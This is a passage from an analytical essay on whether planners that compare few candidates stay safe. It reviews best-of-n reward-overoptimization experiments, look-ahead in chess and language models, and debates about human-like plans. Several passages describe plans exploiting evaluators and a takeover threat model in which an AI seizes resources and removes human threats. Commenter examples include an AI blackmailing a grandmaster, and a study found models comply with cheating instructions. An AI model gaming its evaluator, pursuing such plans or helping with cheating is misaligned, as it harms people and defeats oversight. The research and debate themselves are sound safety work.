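Much of the experimental work follows a design by Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022). True quality is hard to measure, so they used the scores of one "gold" model in its place. They trained other scoring models, the proxies, on preference labels from the gold model, used a proxy to select responses, and then scored the selected responses with the gold model. The gold score first rose with more selection and then fell.

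Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, used this design with a chat model of 1.4 billion parameters. They trained proxies of 44 million parameters on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons. In some cases they scrambled a quarter of the labels to imitate disagreement between human raters. Each proxy scored 12,600 responses to each of 800 prompts. The gold score rose, peaked and declined as n grew with some proxies. When a proxy disagreed with the gold model throughout, the best choice was not to select at all.

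They also built a case where they controlled the errors. They generated 60,000 responses to one prompt and made the proxy exactly right except at the top of its ranking, where a higher proxy score meant a lower true score. With errors only in the top 5 percent, a softer selection rule, set to the right strength, beat best-of-n by 10 percent from about fifty candidates onward. That makes sense, because a list of fifty contains at least one of those responses 92 percent of the time, compared with 14 percent for a list of three.

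Khalaf and colleagues also present a theorem that true quality either moves in one direction as n grows or turns exactly once. They state it for any bounded measure of quality, which is too strong. Suppose the lower half of the score ranking consists of bad plans and the upper half of good ones, except for a band of plans between the top 1 percent and the top 0.01 percent that exploit the evaluator. The chance of choosing a good plan rises from 49 percent with one candidate to 92 percent with five, falls to 8 percent with 300, and rises again to nearly 100 percent with 100,000. For best-of-n, the theorem does hold if quality rises with score and then falls without recovering. Even then, a developer who sees quality rising at n = 10 can't conclude that it will still be rising at n = 100.

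Maths problems have known answers, so they don't require a gold model. *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* reports tests on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, with about 20,000 generated answers per problem and four scoring models. Choosing the answer that the smallest scorer rated highest out of 8,192 made Phi-3-Mini, a small language model, 5.6 percent less accurate than taking a single answer without selection, and made another model, Mistral-7B, 12 percent less accurate. With a larger scorer and the same 8,192 answers, Mistral-7B became 64 percent more accurate.

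List length alone is therefore a poor guide to how much harm selection does. The losses also suggest that the small scorer's errors were not independent of answer quality. Independent errors would at worst have reduced accuracy to that of an unselected answer, but the scorer evidently tended to score certain kinds of wrong answer too highly.

### Drawing many plans without trusting the top score

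In best-of-n, a larger n makes it more likely that the candidates include a good plan, but it also makes the planner rely more on the evaluator's highest scores. Several selection rules let a planner draw more candidates without selecting any harder.

*Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (Sriraman and Block, 2026) derives the simplest method by penalising a planner for making any response more than M times as likely as the proposer did. The planner draws N candidates, keeps the top N/M by score, and picks one at random. With enough draws, this is Taylor's quantilizer with q = 1/M and the proposer as the trusted distribution. With the evaluator that gives a perfect score to the one proposal in 400 that is worthless, a planner that draws 400 plans and picks at random from the top 40 chooses a worthless plan 2.5 percent of the time, and its choices are worth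 0.93 on average. Best-of-n averaged 0.37 with 400 draws and 0.91 at its best list length.

Sriraman and Block also defend ordinary best-of-n. They measure success by *win rate*, the chance that the chosen response is better than a fresh one from the same model, and the evaluator's error by how often it puts two fresh responses in the wrong order. By these measures, they prove that best-of-n with a well-chosen n is optimal up to a logarithmic factor. Best-of-n still fails when n is too large. The evaluator in the table orders 99.5 percent of pairs correctly if the worthless plans really are the worst, but with 400 candidates, best-of-n picks a worthless plan 63 percent of the time.

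Win rate suits chatbots, where people judge responses by comparing them. It is a poor measure of safety, because a slightly inferior plan and a disaster both count as one loss. Best-of-n looks better on this measure partly because a few very bad choices can greatly lower average quality while hardly changing the win rate.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* proposes a more gradual rule called inference-time pessimism. It gives no weight to plans that score below a cutoff and weights the rest in proportion to how far they score above it. The planner draws proposals one at a time and accepts each with a probability proportional to its weight. If scores range evenly from 0 to 1 and the designer sets the rule's caution parameter at 0.02, the cutoff is 0.8. A plan scoring 0.9 then becomes five times as likely as it was under the proposer, and a plan scoring 1.0 ten times as likely, however many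 plans the planner draws. With the right caution setting, the rule keeps the shortfall within a constant factor of the minimum, ¼ · √C · ε. Quality can still drop somewhat as the planner draws more plans, but the guaranteed minimum quality stays the same.

On GSM8K with the smallest scorer, this rule turned Mistral-7B's 12 percent loss into a 4 percent gain. With the better scorer, the cautious rule gained only 53 percent, compared with 64 percent for best-of-n. The comparison was tilted toward the cautious rule, since the researchers picked its best setting but held best-of-n at 8,192 candidates. Best-of-n with a well-chosen n performed about as well as the rule. The researchers suspect that right-or-wrong answers hide their rule's advantage, because their theory predicts that best-of-n is nearly optimal for such answers.

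Khalaf and colleagues keep best-of-n and look for the right n. Their method, HedgeTune, uses a sample of responses with both proxy and true scores to find the point where further selection stops raising the true score. It can also set the strength of the softer rule in their experiment. However, the method requires someone to supply the true scores.

The right amount of caution may also differ from one prompt to the next. *Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) adjusts the selection rule according to how many candidates score close to the maximum. If very few do, the rule favours high scores more strongly, because a cautious rule would seldom select those candidates. If many do, it becomes more cautious. (The paper calls the second case heavy-tailed, which describes the scores, not the evaluator's errors.) In tests on maths, multiple-choice and chat prompts with up to 1,024 candidates,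 quality under best-of-n often rose and then fell, while quality under the cautious rule stopped improving early. The adaptive rule reached higher peaks than the cautious one and avoided the decline seen with best-of-n.

Hsu and colleagues warn that their estimate is noisy with fewer than fifty candidates, so it would not help a planner that considers only five candidates. It is also impossible to tell from the scores alone whether a prompt has many good answers or many overrated ones. Every rule here has a setting that someone must choose, and the best value depends on how wrong the evaluator is.

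### From maths answers to plans

None of these experiments tested a planner choosing among its own internal plans. The inequalities still apply to that case because they depend only on how much selection changes each plan's probability. But they cover only a single choice from a fixed proposer, not a planner that selects at every step or keeps revising its best plan.

The experimental curves are a weaker guide to planners because the tests used separate models as proposer and evaluator, while a planner's two parts may share the same misunderstandings. Someone who forgets that rent is taxable, for example, is more likely both to think of renting out a spare room and to overrate the idea. Such shared mistakes are common among the proposals from the start, so even a search that considers only one proposal can run into them. But training the two parts together might also help, because the evaluator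 would get the most practice on the kinds of plan the proposer produces.

A wrong maths answer scores zero at worst, but a plan can also be far worse than doing nothing, and average accuracy on word problems gives no information about harm of that size. The chat experiments also miss some failures, because a response that both the proxy and the gold model wrongly rate highly counts as a success.

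With maths problems, a developer can check thousands of answers and find the n at which accuracy peaks. The developer can't set n or q this way for a plan that takes a year to carry out, because nobody knows the evaluator's average error over the proposals. To choose cautiously, the developer would have to guess how rare the worst errors are.

Still, quality usually fell only after the search had considered dozens to thousands of candidates, far more than the handful of plans in Turner's examples. The first few candidates nearly always helped. The main exceptions came from evaluators so poor that any selection did harm.

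## How many plans do people and AI systems compare?

The argument's first premise, that a planner compares few candidates before choosing, is largely true of people making quick decisions. In 2003 the psychologists Joseph Johnson and Markus Raab showed handball players video clips of attacks, froze the picture, and asked what the player with the ball could do. The players usually named two or three options and most often chose the first one they had named. Those who named fewer options tended to choose better, presumably because an experienced player's first ideas are usually the best.

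In nine experiments published in 2021, Adam Morris and colleagues studied where the options people consider come from. People thought of options that had worked well in the past, even when past success had no bearing on the task. They then compared only those few options by what did matter for the task. This fits a model in which a learned proposer supplies a short list and a separate evaluator ranks it.

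Comparing only a few plans is sensible when thinking takes substantial effort. If the values of plans follow a normal distribution and the planner judges them exactly, a third candidate raises the value of the best one by 0.28 standard deviations on average, but a seventh raises it by only 0.085. If the effort of considering each candidate is equivalent to losing a tenth of a standard deviation in value, the planner should therefore stop at six. If that effort were a hundred times smaller, it should go on to a little over 300.

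In *A resource-rational analysis of human planning*, Callaway, Lieder and colleagues tested whether people stop planning when more planning is no longer worth its cost. Participants chose a three-step route on a map where every location hid a gain or a loss of up to 10 points. They could uncover any location beforehand for one point. A model that weighed the expected benefit of each click against its cost predicted people's clicks better than standard search methods did, though it left most of the variation unexplained. Participants earned about 70 percent of what the best strategy would have earned. Of their departures from that strategy, 28 percent were stopping too early and 6 percent were stopping too late. Each map had only six routes, all of them in view, so the experiment doesn't show how many plans people think of unaided.

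### How AlphaZero searches

AlphaZero, which DeepMind trained to play chess, shogi and Go without any human games, examines far more possibilities than a person does. For any position, its neural network proposes moves by giving each legal move a probability, and evaluates the position by estimating the final result. Before each move, the program repeats three steps.

1. It starts from the current position and follows the highest-scoring move, position after position, until it reaches one that the network has not yet examined.
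2. The network estimates the result from there and gives probabilities for the moves available.
3. The program adds this estimate to the running average of every move on the path it took.

When its time is up, the program plays the move it has tried most often. In the first step, a move's score is

Q + c · P · √N / (1 + n).

Q is the average estimate for the positions the program has reached through the move, and P is the probability that the network gave the move. N is the number of times the search has passed through the current position, n is how many of those times it took the move, and c sets how much the second term counts. The second term is a bonus for moves with a high P that the program has seldom tried.

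The learned probabilities largely determine which moves the program searches. If two moves keep turning out equally good, the program tries them in proportion to P, so a 60 percent move gets about thirty times as many visits as a 2 percent move. The program can therefore be slow to find a good move that has a low probability. For example, say the 2 percent move leads to positions worth 0.7, on a scale from 0 for a loss to 1 for a win, while all the others lead to positions worth 0.5. If c is 1.25 and an untried move starts with a Q of zero, the program won't try the better move until it has examined about 500 positions. After that it tries little else, and by 1,000 positions the better move has received about half of all visits. Most positions deeper in the tree get only a handful of visits, and there the program looks only at the few moves that the network rates most likely.

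Because of this selectivity, AlphaZero examines far fewer positions than Stockfish, a leading conventional chess engine. *Learning to Play* (2026) describes Stockfish as combining alpha-beta search, which skips lines that cannot affect the choice, with a formula for judging positions. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) reports that AlphaZero examined 80,000 positions a second and Stockfish 70 million, about 875 times as many. AlphaZero was still the stronger player, according to *Learning to Play*.

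AlphaZero's search is narrow only by the standards of chess engines. In one minute it examines 4.8 million positions, each the end of a possible line of play with its own score. Earlier scores affect which line it follows next, so the lines aren't drawn independently and the factor-n bound for best-of-n doesn't apply. Premise 1 is therefore false for AlphaZero on any reasonable count.

The search has some protection against its evaluator's mistakes. Q is an average, so one overrated position among a thousand can raise it by at most 0.001. A higher Q draws more visits to that part of the tree, but the program then plays the position forward by the exact rules of chess, and a position that only looked winning will usually lose its high value. A planner choosing how to run a business has no exact rules for working out where its plans lead, so it has to rely on learned predictions, which may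 contain the same mistakes as its evaluator.

### Look-ahead inside a chess network

Leela Chess Zero is an open-source engine that works like AlphaZero. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied its network without the tree search in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. Without search, the network processes each position once and gives every legal move a probability, yet it reaches a rating above 2600 on the chess site Lichess. No outside program compares moves for it, so any comparison has to happen inside the network.

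The researchers picked 22,500 puzzles that this network solves but a smaller version does not. In one, White sacrifices a knight on g6, Black's pawn takes it, and White gives checkmate with a rook on h4. A network that looks ahead should use information about the rook's move while it chooses the knight's. To test this, the researchers made a small change to the board, such as removing a piece, that affected which move was best. They ran the network on the changed board, copied its internal values for a single square, and pasted them into a run on the original board. They could do this because Leela's network keeps separate values for each of the 64 squares.

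Pasting in the values for the square of the player's *next* move (h4 in the example) cut the log odds of the correct first move by 1.88 on average, enough to lower a probability of 50 percent to 13 percent. The largest effect from any other square averaged 0.55, excluding the square of the first move and the one changed on the board. Jenner and colleagues also trained a simple classifier to read the square of the player's next move from the network's internal values. It was right 92 percent of the time, compared with 15 percent for a classifier trained on a copy of the network with random parameters.

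This is good evidence that the network looks ahead, but Jenner and colleagues followed only one line of play in each puzzle and didn't test whether the network compares it with others. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, used 609 puzzles where the network gave each of two first moves a probability of about one half. Disturbing the values for the first move of one line made the network more likely to choose the other. Disturbing the values for its follow-up move often had the same effect, which suggests that the network's choice depends on where each line leads.

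Cruz looked for two lines because the puzzles had two good ones, so the result doesn't show how many lines the network usually considers. The evidence of looking ahead was much weaker for moves further in the future and had nearly vanished by the seventh move, counting both players' moves. Cruz could not rule out that the network was matching elaborate patterns instead of planning.

Leela's network may not play the winning line even when it has found it. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, read off the move the network would choose if it stopped after each of its layers. They collected 8,648 puzzles where the solution was the top choice partway through but not at the end. The signs of look-ahead were much the same in these puzzles as in the ones the network solved. In 68 percent of the 8,648 puzzles, the network's final choice was a quiet move. When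 the researchers adjusted its internal values to give less weight to the opponent's threats, it solved 72 percent of the puzzles it had failed.

In 97 percent of the failed puzzles, the network estimated a better result after the correct move than after the one it chose. It would have solved these puzzles if it had compared the two moves using its own estimates. The network therefore does not simply propose moves, score them and choose the best one internally. Habits learned from ordinary games, where safe moves are usually best, can outweigh a sequence of moves that the network has worked out.

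The full engine, with tree search on, solves these puzzles if it has enough time. Sandmann and colleagues found that it needed more search to do so with the network's final move probabilities than with those from the layer before. On puzzles that the network already solved, the final layer helped. Whether a learned proposer reduces or increases the search needed thus depends on how well the moves it tends to favor suit the position.

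### An agent that learned to plan by itself

Sokoban is a puzzle where the player pushes boxes onto marked squares in a small walled grid. A careless push can leave a box permanently stuck, so planning ahead helps. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studied an agent that had learned to play Sokoban by trial and error, with no built-in search or model of how the boxes move.

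The researchers trained simple classifiers on the agent's internal values to predict, for each square of the grid, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. Together, the predictions trace routes from the boxes to the targets. The classifiers did far better than ones given only the grid, so the agent was evidently storing something like a plan.

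To check that the agent used this plan, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route, which the agent normally takes, and a long one. They then altered the agent's internal values to encode the long route. When the route was the agent's own path, the agent followed the long one in 90 to 99 percent of trials, depending on the layer altered, compared with about 30 percent after random changes of similar size. When the route was a box's path, the success rate was 56 to 81 percent, compared with 4 to 32 percent after random changes.

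The agent seems to plan forward from the boxes and backward from the targets at the same time. In some levels it first plans an obvious route that is blocked, then replaces it with a longer one that works. Its plans become more accurate when it is forced to stand still for the first five steps, which gives it fifteen extra rounds of computation.

Bush and colleagues describe the agent as extending several plans in parallel. But the agent has four boxes to move, and at least some of these plans are parts of one overall plan, not rival plans for the same box. When the agent replaces a blocked route, it compares two options for the same job, but one after the other. They don't report how many rival routes the agent considers.

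### Rhymes that a language model prepares in advance

For language models, much of the evidence comes from poetry. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, as it wrote rhyming couplets. When the first line ended in "grab it", internal features representing "rabbit" and "habit" became active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When the researchers suppressed the features for one word and activated those for another, the model wrote a line that led up to the new word instead. The same intervention had no effect at other points in the text.

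Two candidate rhymes make a short list, but the list may be short because few words rhyme with "grab it". The experiment also shows only that the model prepared two endings, not that it scored complete second lines and chose the best.

Later work with other models has had mixed results. *What's the plan?* (2026) found that steering a model's internal values changed the rhyme it wrote or the answer it gave. It concluded that this kind of planning is universal in language models and appears in those with as few as a billion parameters. In *Where's the Plan?*, Ma and Rui tested three families of open models at more than ten sizes. In all three families, they could read the coming rhyme from the internal values at the end of the first line, and more clearly in larger models. But only Gemma-3-27B relied on that information when it wrote the rhyme.

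These results can both be right. Steering shows that a model responds to a plan someone inserts, whereas Ma and Rui's test, which swapped in values from another run, shows whether the model depends on what it had stored there itself. *(How) Do LLMs Plan in One Forward Pass?* also found that models often identify a rhyme early but that even large ones seldom plan far ahead. Some models did plan in simple cases. For example, a model about to write "accountant" wrote "an" rather than "a" because of the upcoming word, and removing that word's features changed the output.

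There is a theoretical sense in which a language model takes account of every way a text could continue. The probability it should give to the next word is

P(next word) = Σ P(continuation) · P(next word | continuation),

where the sum runs over all possible continuations. Yan, Zhu and Sanborn (2026), in *Large Language Models Can Take False First Steps at Inference-time Planning*, start from this formula. It might seem to turn every language model into an enormous search. But the formula weights continuations by how likely they are, not by how good they are, so it adds no optimization pressure, however many continuations it covers.

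In practice, models look more short-sighted. Yan and colleagues had two open models, with seven and eight billion parameters, write lists of sixty guesses at the heights of random British adults. The researchers then tried to predict later guesses from the models' internal values at earlier points. Their predictions were much worse for guesses further ahead. Predictions of guesses a few places ahead improved as the list got longer, eventually accounting for nearly 80 percent of the variation in one model's guesses and almost all of it in the other's.

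Yan and colleagues take the improvement to mean that a model's plan becomes more stable as its own writing fills the context. Another possible explanation is that the lists became more repetitive, because the models always wrote their most likely next word. Readers can't tell from either explanation how many alternatives a model considered for each guess.

A model that writes out its reasoning before answering can compare plans in a different way, by describing one after another. There, a reader can count the plans on the page. The count would leave out any options that the network weighed and dropped while producing each word. (Best-of-n is a search outside the model.)

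### Why training might not teach a network to search

Some researchers expected training to produce networks that search, because training tends to favour simple solutions, and a short program that searches for a good action can replace a huge list of what to do in every situation. The essay *Gradient descent doesn’t select for inner search* disputes this, arguing that a short program may take a lot of computation to run. Its extreme example is bogosort, which may be the shortest sorting program but is impractically slow because it shuffles a list at random until the list happens to be in order.

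Gradient descent, the method that adjusts a network's parameters in training, works with a fixed amount of computation per answer. In the essay's example, a network is limited to 50 sequential steps of 100 million multiplications each, or 5 billion in total. If judging a plan took a billion, the network could judge five, with no computation left to come up with them. It might do better to use all its computation on one well-informed response. Modern networks have many parameters for storing rules of thumb, so they gain little from a more compact method. Shah's calculation, described earlier, concerned how many plans a model has enough computation to compare. According to the essay, training may not teach a model to compare even that many.

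The essay allows for exceptions. Rules of thumb don't help much when a task has few regularities to exploit, as with mazes that change every time, so a network may learn to search instead. Sokoban seems to be such a task, since the layout differs from level to level, and the agent did learn something like search. Future training methods might also restrict how much information a network can store, much as the genome restricts what evolution can pass on, which would make compact methods more valuable. The argument also applies only to comparing candidates. A network could still steer toward a goal without comparing any, as a thermostat does in a very simple way.

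In the comments, Wentworth objected to this definition of search, much as he did in his exchange with Shah, because a planner can search while looking at few complete solutions. Someone planning a trip to the grocery store might first find a free hour, then pick a store near wherever they will be, and then notice that the frozen food has to go straight home. Each of these thoughts rules out a vast number of plans without the person having to list them. The essay's author replied that people perhaps evaluate a few dozen possibilities directly, while AlphaZero considers tens of thousands of positions, so human reasoning is not very search-like. These numbers are rough guesses, but the two mainly disagree about whether a low count matters if something other than scoring has already removed most of the bad plans.

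Another reader expected networks to learn a mixture, with many rules of thumb guiding a short and efficient search. The author agreed that networks might already be doing this, but thought that the search would then contribute only a tiny part of the optimization and that most would come from whatever had produced the starting point.

The two sides also disagreed about whether AlphaZero's network performs search when it plays without its tree search. One reader was sure that it does, and the author expected that it does not. The later experiments on Leela's network, which is of the same kind, found that it looks ahead and does some weighing of two lines of play, which is more than a set of rules about the current position would need. They found nothing like the thousands of lines that the full engine examines.

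Nobody appears to have measured how many plans a neural network compares in a single pass. In the chess and poetry experiments, researchers detected particular moves or words because they already knew which ones to look for, and the networks may have considered others that the researchers had no reason to test. The language models in these studies were also choosing rhymes, short answers and numbers rather than courses of action. There is not even a rough estimate of n for a model planning a week of work, and the main argument that n is small is that comparing many plans would take too much computation.

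## Does learning from human text make a system's plans human-like, and would that make them safe?

A short list protects a planner only if few of the proposals exploit the evaluator (premise 4), and the main reason to expect this is that the proposals are human-like (premise 3). Language models are the most favourable case for both premises, because developers first train them to predict the next word in a large body of text, most of it written by people. If the woman with the budget asked one for help, it would probably suggest cancelling subscriptions and renting out the spare room, because people have often written that advice. Researchers disagree about what happens when the problem is much harder and nobody has written down a good answer.

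### What a random successful plan would look like

Rob Bensinger expects plans for very hard goals to be deadly by default. In *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin*, a 2023 essay published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that warns of extreme risks from AI, he imagined drawing a plan at random, weighted by length, from all those that could be written in a formal language. We know only that the plan would achieve something far beyond present human ability, such as inventing a fast computer emulation of a whole human brain. He thinks carrying it out would very probably kill everyone.

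Bensinger reasons that a plan that can do something so hard will usually involve acquiring knowledge and technology that could do many other things too. Whatever its goal, the plan is also more likely to work if it gathers resources and removes potential threats. Both endanger people, because our bodies, food and air are usable material and because we might build a rival AI. He concludes that the danger comes from the task itself and doesn't depend on the planner being malicious or self-aware.

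One reader of the essay didn't see why deadly plans should dominate if the only condition is success. The usual way to weight by length is to halve a plan's probability for every extra bit needed to write it down. Compare a modest plan with a version that adds instructions for seizing resources. If the addition takes k bits and raises the chance of success from s₀ to s₁, then among successful plans the odds of the seizing version against the modest one are

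2⁻ᵏ · s₁/s₀.

With k = 20, the seizing version starts out about a million times less likely than the modest plan, so it comes out ahead only if it is more than a million times more likely to succeed. That could be true for a task like brain emulation, but not for household budgeting.

Wentworth has argued that plan length makes safe plans less likely. In *What's Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?*, a paraphrased dialogue with him about plans for curing cancer, he says that acquiring resources takes few bits to specify, while human values take many. A plan that gathers resources and also respects everyone's interests would then be longer than one that only gathers resources. If modest plans nearly always fail and plans that respect everyone's interests are long, most of the probability goes to plans that gather resources without respecting those interests. Nobody has estimated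 these lengths for a real goal, so the conclusion rests on intuition about how hard the goal is.

A reader of the dialogue questioned that point by replacing "cure cancer" with other tasks, from beating a chess grandmaster to taking over the galaxy. The argument has the same structure for each task, yet chess programs beat grandmasters without seizing anything. The reader asked why curing cancer should be more like conquering the galaxy than like chess. Some replies proposed that a task becomes dangerous when it is both difficult and closely tied to the real world. The reader found this sensible but saw no reason to set the threshold at one level of difficulty instead of at half or ten times that level.

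Bensinger claims that current methods will produce systems whose plans resemble randomly chosen ones more than they resemble the plans of a civilisation of brilliant humans, though he knows that nobody will actually choose plans at random. He extends this claim to systems trained to imitate people, if they ever become capable enough to invent brain emulation. In his view, most ways of predicting humans well don't involve being human, just as a program can predict clouds without being a cloud. He agrees that a system would be much safer if it drew its plans from a far narrower space, which is close to what the argument's advocates think they have. But he doubts that good behaviour in training shows that a system will still draw its plans from that space when it works on new science.

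### Cannell's reply

Jacob Cannell, who writes about neuroscience and AI, rejected this picture in the thread under *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* on the forum LessWrong. "Distilling" a neural network means training a second network to reproduce its output. Cannell considers language models distillations of human brains, because brains produced the text the models are trained on. He expects the models to learn much the same internal functions as we do, along with our biases and limitations. If the text records people's thinking, it also records their plans and value judgements, and the model learns those too.

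He had argued this for years, and his essay *The Brain as a Universal Learning Machine* reported that some artificial networks develop internal representations much like those in the corresponding regions of the cortex. Quintin Pope, another critic of Bensinger, added that human plans also come from search on several levels, yet don't look like random samples from the space of plans. Presumably he meant that evolution searched for brains and brains search for ideas. Bensinger's essay attributes the difference between human plans and random ones to complicated machinery in the human brain, which AI developers would have to reproduce or replace with something equally safe.

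One commenter objected that Cannell's argument would also imply human-like thinking in an ideal predictor with unlimited computing power, one that considers every program that could have generated its data and gives more weight to shorter ones. Such a predictor would learn from the same data as people do, with a similar objective, yet nobody would expect it to think like a person. Cannell answered that it would contain detailed simulations of actual humans, so people in a simulated world would have written the text drawn from it. The commenter replied that having humans somewhere inside a model doesn't mean that they write its plans.

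Both of them can be right, because a planner can use a predictor in two ways. If it uses the predictor to generate the text a person would write next and treats that text as its plan, the simulated human is the proposer, and the plan is human-like to the extent that the prediction is accurate. If it generates its own plans and uses the predictor only to forecast how people will react, the predictor's human-likeness doesn't support premise 3 and might make the planner better at manipulating people. Cannell himself pointed out that agents with identical models of the world would make different plans if they had different goals.

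The commenter also wanted evidence that a network's concepts match ours, since similar training data and similar methods of encoding it don't establish that. Someone else suggested a better version of Bensinger's argument: human plans come from a distribution shaped by our biology and culture, and a network without that background will draw from a distribution that differs from ours more than any two people's differ from each other. This commenter asked Cannell about alien children raised on Earth with nothing but television, video games and the internet, to test how much he thought the data mattered. Cannell expected mostly earthlings in alien bodies, if their brains were of similar size and had evolved along roughly parallel lines. The commenter expected the children to remain alien, though less so than a language model.

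*LLM cognition is probably not human-like* asks whether a network that aliens trained on their own internet would think like the aliens or use the same mechanisms that today's models use on human text. If it would use the same mechanisms, then learning from people doesn't make a network work like a person. But premise 3 concerns only how likely each plan is, so even a mechanism very unlike a human's would satisfy it by predicting people's plans accurately. The mechanism matters most on new problems, where the network has to extrapolate because there are no human answers to predict.

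Text is also an incomplete record of planning. In an exchange on *All of jacob_cannell's Comments + Replies*, a critic objected that people never put most of their thoughts into words. Cannell answered that a network can infer thoughts from language just as it infers the three-dimensional world from flat images. These omissions may help a proposer. The woman with the budget might consider a dozen ideas and write to a friend about two, so a model trained on her writing learns from ideas she has already screened. But text also contains many schemes that nobody would carry out, such as the crimes in detective novels.

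Cannell never claimed that being human-like would be enough to make an AI safe. He conceded in the thread that his points apply equally to humans, who are not aligned with one another by default. Elsewhere he wrote that an AI could be perfectly human and still be extremely dangerous, and that alignment is "mostly orthogonal" to whether a mind is human or alien. But he thought developers had reason for hope, because they can influence a model's values by choosing what it reads.

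### Similar words, similar concepts, similar choices

A model's wording is certainly human-like, but it doesn't show where the model's plans came from. People often treat fluent writing as evidence that a model thinks as they do, yet a tax scheme written in perfect accountant's English could rest on an idea that no accountant has ever had. In *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, Futrell and Mahowald (2025) start from the fact that models can produce fluent, grammatical text. They reject both the view that this is irrelevant to the study of human language and the view that it makes linguistic theory unnecessary.

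Evidence about concepts is more mixed. *Do deep neural networks have brain-like representations?*, a review of work in neuroscience and AI, describes disagreements among experts about how closely networks' representations match the brain's. In 2025, Chen Shani and colleagues compared language models with classic psychological data on categories. The models grouped things much as people do, for example putting robins and penguins together as birds, but were much worse at reproducing finer judgements, such as that a robin is a more typical bird than a penguin. If concepts such as consent or ownership behave in the same way, a model would agree with people about clear cases but diverge on unusual ones, which clever plans tend to involve.

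People also differ in their concepts, and models seem to reproduce less of that variety. Sonia Murthy, Tomer Ullman and Jennifer Hu tested this in 2025 by having models simulate many individuals. No model matched the conceptual diversity of real people, and models further trained to suit human preferences generally did worse than those trained only to follow instructions.

Models show the same narrowness when they come up with ideas. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (2026) reports an experiment in which native and non-native English speakers wrote creative metaphors. The researchers then tried to simulate the whole pool of writers with models from three families. They gave the models personas based on the participants' real backgrounds, prompted them in the participants' native languages, and made their word choice more random. Every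 simulated pool was less diverse than every human pool, and pushing the models further increased variety only by making the text degenerate.

Different models also tend to produce similar ideas. *IDEAFix* (2026) tested prompts meant to make models more creative and found that their solutions remained similar and leaned heavily toward digital technology. According to *Magic, Madness, Heaven, Sin* (2026), a survey of research on output diversity, each additional essay by a model adds less new material than one by a person, and the difference grows as the collection does. *Is Convergence Inevitable?* (2026) traces the similarity to base models, which have learned only to predict text, so later training may not fully explain it. The size of the effect is still open to dispute, and *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (2026) re-evaluates the evidence for it.

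When a model's proposals lack variety, a long list of them may contain only a few different ideas. Suppose a model proposes the same money-saving idea 80 percent of the time and four others 5 percent of the time each. A list of ten proposals then contains only 2.6 different ideas on average. This limits optimization pressure because the evaluator has less to choose from, but it also makes an unusual good idea harder to find. The lack of variety doesn't help if the most frequent idea is the one that exploits the evaluator, and a second model might miss the problem if it has the same blind spot. A popular model could also give the same bad idea to millions of households, whereas one person's bad idea usually affects only one.

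A system with ideas similar to people's can still make different choices. In 2025, Vanessa Cheung, Maximilian Maier and Falk Lieder compared chatbots with people on moral dilemmas and on problems where individuals could make sacrifices for a group. The chatbots were more altruistic than people in the group problems. In the dilemmas, they preferred inaction more strongly than people did, and most leaned toward answering "no", so they could reverse their advice when the researchers reworded the question. The evidence suggested that these biases came from the extra training that turns a text predictor into a chatbot.

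More worryingly, a study by Nils Köbis and colleagues that year found that language models were far more likely than people to comply with instructions to cheat outright. Participants gave the instructions to an agent, either another person or a model, for tasks where cheating earned money. Warnings against the specific kind of cheating reduced the models' compliance but usually didn't eliminate it. Human plans are safe in practice partly because other people refuse to carry out the bad ones. A system could propose only human-like plans and still be less likely than a person to refuse bad ones.

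These experiments involved single decisions, whereas a plan can have many steps. They also used models with training beyond text prediction. Later training by reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards, may make a proposer less human-like. On the available evidence, premise 3 holds well for wording and roughly for common concepts, but is doubtful for the variety of ideas and for choices between them.

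### Harmful plans that people already make

Ordinary people propose fraud, coercion and ways of gaming a target often enough that a faithful imitator would propose them too. Employees of the American bank Wells Fargo, under pressure to meet sales targets, opened millions of accounts that customers had not asked for, and by 2016 the bank had fired about 5,300 people over it. The accounts raised the number that managers were watching without producing the business it was supposed to measure. Many employees came up with this evaluator-exploiting plan, or copied it, without any wide search.

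Commenters discussing *What’s Up With Confusingly Pervasive Goal Directedness?* gave more elaborate examples of how a powerful AI might pursue a goal. To win at chess, it might drug the grandmaster, or casually ask about his trip to Madrid so that he realises the AI knows about his affair. To found a billion-dollar company, one commenter suggested, it might build a modest software business and then cause hyperinflation. They meant to illustrate dangerous machine planning, but people thought of these plans in a few minutes, and a model trained on the discussion could repeat them.

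Whether such plans are a problem for premise 4 depends on the evaluator. The woman with the budget could leave the rent off her tax return, press her elderly mother for a loan, or put off her bills until month thirteen. If her evaluator counts only money over twelve months, all three score well. If it also counts lawbreaking and harm to her family, the first two score badly and only the postponed bills might still score well. A human-like proposer is therefore less safe with a narrow evaluator than inside a person, whose conscience and fear of getting caught also influence what they do.

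Suppose one proposal in fifty is harmful in a way that the evaluator misses, and that such proposals outscore the rest. The planner then chooses a harmful plan 6 percent of the time when it picks from three proposals, 18 percent when it picks from ten and 87 percent when it picks from a hundred. If a better evaluator catches nine in ten of these harmful plans, the rate with three proposals falls to 0.6 percent. So when proposals are human-like, moderate improvements to the evaluator can greatly reduce the risk. They would help much less with a planner that searched every possible plan, because it could find whatever errors remained.

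Human-like plans are also easier to check, because people have long experience with human misbehaviour. Auditors know what false accounts look like, and judges know what blackmail is. A person reading a plan is more likely to recognise a familiar trick than a sequence of actions that no human would have considered. But one commenter under *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* expected language models to be unsafe much as humans are, "plus some changes in the price of things", and added that such changes can make a huge difference. Fraud would be more common if it cost a few cents instead of a month of a skilled person's work. Audits and courts also rely on wrongdoers being few, and on most of them being slow and afraid of punishment.

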